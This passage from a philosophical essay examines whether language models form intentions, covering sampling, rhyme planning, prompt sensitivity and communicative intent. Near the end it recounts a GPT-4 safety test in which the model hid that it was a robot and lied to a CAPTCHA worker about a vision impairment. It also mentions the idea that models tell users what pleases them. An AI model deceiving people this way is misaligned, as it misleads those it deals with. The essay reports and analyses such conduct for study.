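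Williams therefore thinks commitment is the mark of intention that both candidates show least clearly. At the newline, several possible endings are active at once, and all of them seem to influence the words that follow. The sampling routine then draws the last word, so Williams says the model might write "rabbit" in seven of ten runs and something else in the other three. An intention to write "rabbit" would have ruled out the alternatives, but the model is only biased towards that word. Williams allows that researchers may find a representation that does settle which word the model writes. But the lack of commitment may be common to these networks, since they always have many features active at once and a bias is enough for their tasks.

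### A line that could end two ways

Seven in ten is Williams's illustration, not a measurement, but it is worth following such a split through a line to see where the ending is settled. Suppose 70% of a model's second lines end in "rabbit" and 30% in "habit", and all of them begin "His hunger was". Of the lines that end in "rabbit", 80% continue with "like a" and 20% with "a". Of those that end in "habit", 10% continue with "like a" and 90% with "a". Once the model has written "like a", the chance that the line will end in "rabbit" is

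$$\frac{0.7\times 0.8}{0.7\times 0.8+0.3\times 0.1}=\frac{0.56}{0.59}\approx 0.95.$$

Suppose also that "starving" follows "like a" in 50% of the "rabbit" lines that reach those words and in 5% of the "habit" lines. Suppose "powerful" follows "a" in 5% of the "rabbit" lines and 40% of the "habit" lines.

| Text of the second line so far | Chance of "rabbit" | Chance of "habit" |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 70% | 30% |
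| His hunger was | 70% | 30% |
| His hunger was like a | 95% | 5% |
| His hunger was like a starving | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| His hunger was a | 34% | 66% |
| His hunger was a powerful | 6% | 94% |

One draw in the middle of the line removes most of the uncertainty, when the routine picks "like" with a probability of 59% or "a" with 41%. The last word is almost determined before it is sampled, so its randomness, which Williams emphasizes, matters less than it seems to.

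The objection based on comparing runs is harder to answer. As in the twenty-questions argument, all the runs share the same activations up to the newline. If those activations lead to "habit" in 30 runs out of 100, they had not fixed the choice of "rabbit".

The model may still have settled on something less specific than a particular word. If all 100 lines rhyme with "grab it", it could be committed to rhyming without having chosen the word, just as Bratman's traveller commits to a flight before she knows how she will get to the airport. The sampling objection counts against an intention to write a particular word, and each more general intention needs its own version of the argument.

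### Words, settings and fallback plans

Perhaps the model commits itself as it writes, as people sometimes make up their minds by starting. It is undecided between "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, but almost certain to write "rabbit" after "like a starving". However, those words may have ruled out "habit" without the model having decided anything. Similarly, a traveller who happens to turn left out of her hotel may find ten minutes later that only the bus stop is within reach. She will take the bus, though she never decided to. A written phrase can carry a commitment, as the forgetful traveller's diary does, but the diary records a decision she had made, whereas "like" may only be the result of a random draw.

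Another possible reply is to remove the chance by setting the temperature to zero, but this can't create a commitment if a commitment is a state of the network at the newline, before the first word. The activations there are the same at every temperature, so "habit" is just as active at zero. The setting only makes the software always take the most likely token, so the model writes "like" every time and every line ends in "rabbit".

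Always choosing the most likely token can even produce the less likely ending. Suppose the lines that end in "rabbit" have three possible openings, with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 20%, while all the lines that end in "habit" share one opening, with a probability of 30%. The model would then end on "habit" every time, although "rabbit" has a total probability of 70%.

If we judge the network together with the software that picks its words, the combined system does reach the same ending every time, but that ending can still be fragile. A model that gives "like" a 51% probability and "a" 49% will always produce "like" at temperature zero, yet an extra comma in the prompt might reverse the choice.

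A little randomness is also compatible with commitment. Someone who firmly intends to take a cab may occasionally walk past the cab rank because they are distracted. If a model wrote "rabbit" in 999 of 1,000 runs, and still returned to it when researchers inserted words that made it harder to reach, we could treat the one run that produced "habit" as a slip. The sampling objection therefore depends on how likely the alternative words are, not merely on the fact that the model samples.

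Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep rival options in play. Good planners keep a plan B in case things go wrong, and often carry out plan A in a way that leaves plan B open. The traveller might walk to the cab rank along the street where the bus stops, so that the bus remains an option. On this view, a model can be committed to "rabbit" even while "habit" is active and influences the words leading up to it. Human commitment isn't absolute. According to Carruthers's *The Will*, which summarizes part of a 2025 book, intentions tend to sustain themselves and keep competing possibilities out of consideration, but they withstand temptation only "to some degree".

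Treating "habit" as a fallback plan explains why rivals are active together, but it explains the split between runs less well. In the invented example, the model writes "habit" in 30 of 100 runs even though nothing has blocked "rabbit". If "habit" were a fallback, it should almost never appear while "rabbit" is available and should usually appear once "rabbit" is blocked. Lindsey and colleagues found something like the second half of this pattern when they suppressed "rabbit" in Haiku. One could test the first half by sampling the line a few hundred times without intervening and counting the endings.

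### Instability from one prompt to the next

A model's behaviour can differ between runs of the same prompt, and it can also change when the prompt changes slightly. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, regard this sensitivity to the prompt as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. If a small rewording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its outputs as means to one goal.

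They suggest two replies without fully endorsing either. One accepts the instability but treats each session as a separate agent. A conversation about poetry and one about chess then involve two agents, and only the second wants to win at chess. Within each session, beliefs, desires and intentions may still best explain how the model does difficult things well. The other reply denies that the model's underlying goal is unstable. The model may always be trying to please the user, and may tell different users different things because it doesn't always say what it believes. On this view, inconsistent answers are evidence that the model is lying rather than that it has no mind.

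The first reply concedes very little about intentions that last across one response. An intention to use induction only has to last until the end of the proof, not until the next conversation. Instability within the session would count against it, and there is some evidence of that. For example, one inserted sentence easily changed a model's next move in the grid. A drawback of the reply is that if every rewording creates a new agent, "the agent keeps its intentions" may only mean that the model behaves consistently as long as nobody disturbs it.

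The second reply is harder to test, because almost any answer could be an attempt to please someone. Even if the reply is right, a standing aim of pleasing the user is more like a desire than an intention. It would not settle whether to prove the theorem by induction or by differences, since either proof might please the user.

Goldstein and Levinstein propose testing whether a model's strategies in games survive changes to the prompt. Such tests are needed because the existing evidence is ambiguous. In one study they cite, GPT-3 and GPT-4 played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. GPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had previously been the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein see this as a sign that models can reason strategically about other players, but it could just as well be the sensitivity to context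 that worries them.

Newer evidence cited for intentions comes from coding agents, which write a list of steps, work through it, run tests and try again when something fails. Three features of these agents complicate the claim that they have intentions. Users set their goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and their behaviour comes from several sources that may conflict, including pretraining, later training and the instructions in the prompt. The first two don't seem to weaken the claim much. An employee can form intentions in pursuit of an employer's goals, and someone with severe amnesia can still intend to finish a sentence. The third is more serious, because intentions should be consistent with each other. An agent whose training and instructions conflict may behave as if it had competing desires and no way to choose between them.

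### Judging by behaviour or by inner states

Two philosophical traditions would judge this by different criteria. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them best explains its behaviour, whatever is going on inside. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske require internal states that represent the right things and play the right roles.

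In the odd-numbers proof, an interpretationist would ask how well we can predict the model's behaviour by supposing that it intends to use induction. We would expect it to set up suitable notation, fix an algebraic slip and continue, and return to induction after a digression. If it does this reliably, it doesn't matter to an interpretationist whether the method is stored in the activations, read from the word "induction" or worked out again at every line. It would matter to a representationalist, because a model that works out the method again each time has no state that functions as a decision. A representationalist would be interested in the "rabbit" feature even if it affected only one line of one poem, while an interpretationist would want a wider pattern of behaviour before attributing an intention.

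*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a behavioural test by Ward and colleagues that suits the first approach. Roughly, a system intended to cause an outcome if it changes its behaviour when that outcome is already guaranteed. Suppose GPT-4 tells a user with a heart attack to call an ambulance. If it gives different advice when the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, then it intended to get the user to call one. The test rules out a model that recites the same advice whatever happens. However, it doesn't show that anything lasted from the start of the reply to the end, and a model that just gives the most fitting answer to each message would also pass.

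Goldstein and Levinstein think that representationalists have the easier task, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals but only limited evidence about its behaviour. Friedman and Duede disagree, arguing that internal evidence means little until we know how the system behaves in many different settings. For example, a probe for truth may not distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that merely accepts it for present purposes, as a lawyer might accept a client's story. We tell these apart in people by changing the evidence or the stakes and seeing what they do.

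Friedman and Duede draw a comparison with neuroscience research on weakly electric fish, which scientists had studied by applying electrical signals to the whole body. After observing how the fish catch prey, the scientists tried the more localized signals that prey produce and found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede would vary the training and standing instructions, the wording and purpose of the prompt, the available tools, and how much of the conversation the model can still read.

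They are right that the couplet evidence is narrow. To learn whether "rabbit" is a goal that Haiku pursues, one would have to see what it does when the user asks for a longer line, forbids animals halfway through or supplies an unhelpful word. But behaviour alone wouldn't be enough, since ordinary play can't distinguish the improvising host in Bulls and Cows from one with a secret number. One would have to replay the same game from the middle or examine the model's internals. Friedman and Duede accept that such work has a place, though not the main one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studies an agent that moves through a grid towards a goal, both by comparing its moves with the best possible ones and by analysing its internal representations.

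### Intentions to communicate

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models lack the intentions needed to mean anything by their words. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her words are about an animal or a piece of sports equipment depending on which she has in mind. If she means the animal, it is enough that her thought about it explains why she says what she does. She doesn't have to think about her intention or be able to describe it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this kind of intention implicit and argue that models lack even that.

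One of their reasons is that a model receives text as numbered tokens, which often don't match meaningful units of language, and that "bat" gets the same vector in both senses. But the vector is the same only at the start of processing. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, attention then updates it using the earlier words, so "bat" in a story about a cave and "bat" in a cricket report lead to different activations.

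Their argument from training is that models learn to predict tokens, so any implicit intentions would be to predict tokens. But the training objective doesn't determine what a model comes to represent. Representing a rhyme or a method of proof may be the best way to predict the text. And if a model did intend to produce certain tokens later, that would be a future-directed intention, though a strange one. The argument would count against an intention to tell the user something, but would leave open an intention to end a line with a particular word.

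Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that sampling can lead a model to give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions. When Sita gives directions, she may choose among several wordings, but they all express the same belief. This is a better version of the sampling objection than the one about "rabbit" and "habit", because a poet could reasonably choose either word, while inconsistent directions can send someone to the wrong station. How often the objection applies depends on the question. A model may name the same capital of France in a thousand runs, but give a different answer in every second run when asked to name a food.

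If an implicit intention is only a representation that explains what the speaker says, the "rabbit" feature counts as one, because it explains what Haiku writes. It is still unclear whether the feature represents rabbits or only the word, though the line that ended in "hare" suggests that it represents the animal.

Some philosophers deny that words need a speaker's intention to have meaning. On Ruth Millikan's view, which *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) applies to models, a word has meaning because of the history that explains why speakers keep reproducing it. A model's words could then be meaningful without any accompanying mental state. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this does not show that models have intentions. That overview finds no strong evidence that models have the forms of agency people attribute to them.

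*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) is more open to the idea that models have communicative intentions in a limited sense, in which they form sub-goals while pursuing a goal set by a user. Its example is from OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4. The model asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs, and the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason privately, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The written reasoning fits an intention to mislead, and the message carries out that intention. However, the plan was already in the text when GPT-4 wrote the message, so the example leaves open whether the model was committed to deceiving the worker or was continuing a text in which someone had decided to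 do so.

### Whose intention would it be?

People with beliefs and goals wrote most of the text that language models learn from, so a model can predict a text better if it infers what the writer was trying to do. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that models sometimes form partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence the text they generate much as the writer's own intentions would.

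Andreas illustrates the idea with a toy experiment on an invented encyclopedia, which has three kinds of author in equal numbers. Some believe one set of claims, some believe another, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. A small network was trained on 10,000 of their articles without author labels. After five claims, a probe could identify the kind of author from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first kind of author, it produced that author's claims 89% of the time. The network as a whole had no consistent view of the world, since it contradicted itself from one article to the next, but it could write a single article as an author with a consistent view.

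At the start, such a model's predictions aren't tied to any particular author's beliefs. Each word the routine samples narrows the range of authors who might have written the text, and the model's next predictions have to fit those who remain. If a sentence begins by calling rutabagas sentient, the model should continue it as someone who believes that would.

On this view, the 70/30 split in the table could measure uncertainty about an intention rather than the strength of one. Of all the poets who might have written the first line, 70% plan to use "rabbit" and 30% plan to use "habit". Each poet has decided, but it isn't yet settled which of them the model is continuing. Similarly, a detective can think a suspect is 70% likely to be planning an escape to Rome without intending to go there herself. One important difference is that the model's estimate helps produce the line it is about.

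Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a student starts to prove the odd-numbers theorem by induction and a teacher interrupts with a shorter proof. The student intends to use induction and then abandons it, but the writer planned the interruption from the beginning and never meant to finish the induction. This difference is easy to overlook in an ordinary answer, where the assistant is both the character who says "I" and the writer of the text. When "Wait" appears in a chain of thought, the model may have dropped a method that was guiding its writing, or it may have been writing a character who has second thoughts. If researchers deleted the discovery that seemed to prompt "Wait" and the word still appeared at about the same place, that would suggest the model was writing such a character.

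The network's weights are unlikely to have any of these intentions, because the same weights may be used to answer thousands of people at once, producing an induction proof for one and a proof by differences for another. Andreas likewise denies that a language model as a whole has communicative intentions. A single run of the network on one conversation is a better candidate, and is close to the agents that Goldstein and Levinstein assign to each session in their first reply.

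The answer then depends on whether the run includes the sampling routine and the text written so far. Goldstein and Levinstein tend to treat representation as a question about the language model, and action as a question about the chatbot that people build by sampling from it. An intention involves both, which favours the chatbot. The draw between "like" and "a" happens outside the network, as if a stranger had tossed a coin and told the traveller which flight to take. The chatbot includes the draw, so it is more like a traveller who tosses the coin herself. People who can't choose between two equally good flights sometimes do this, and they have formed an intention if they then book the flight and stop comparing.
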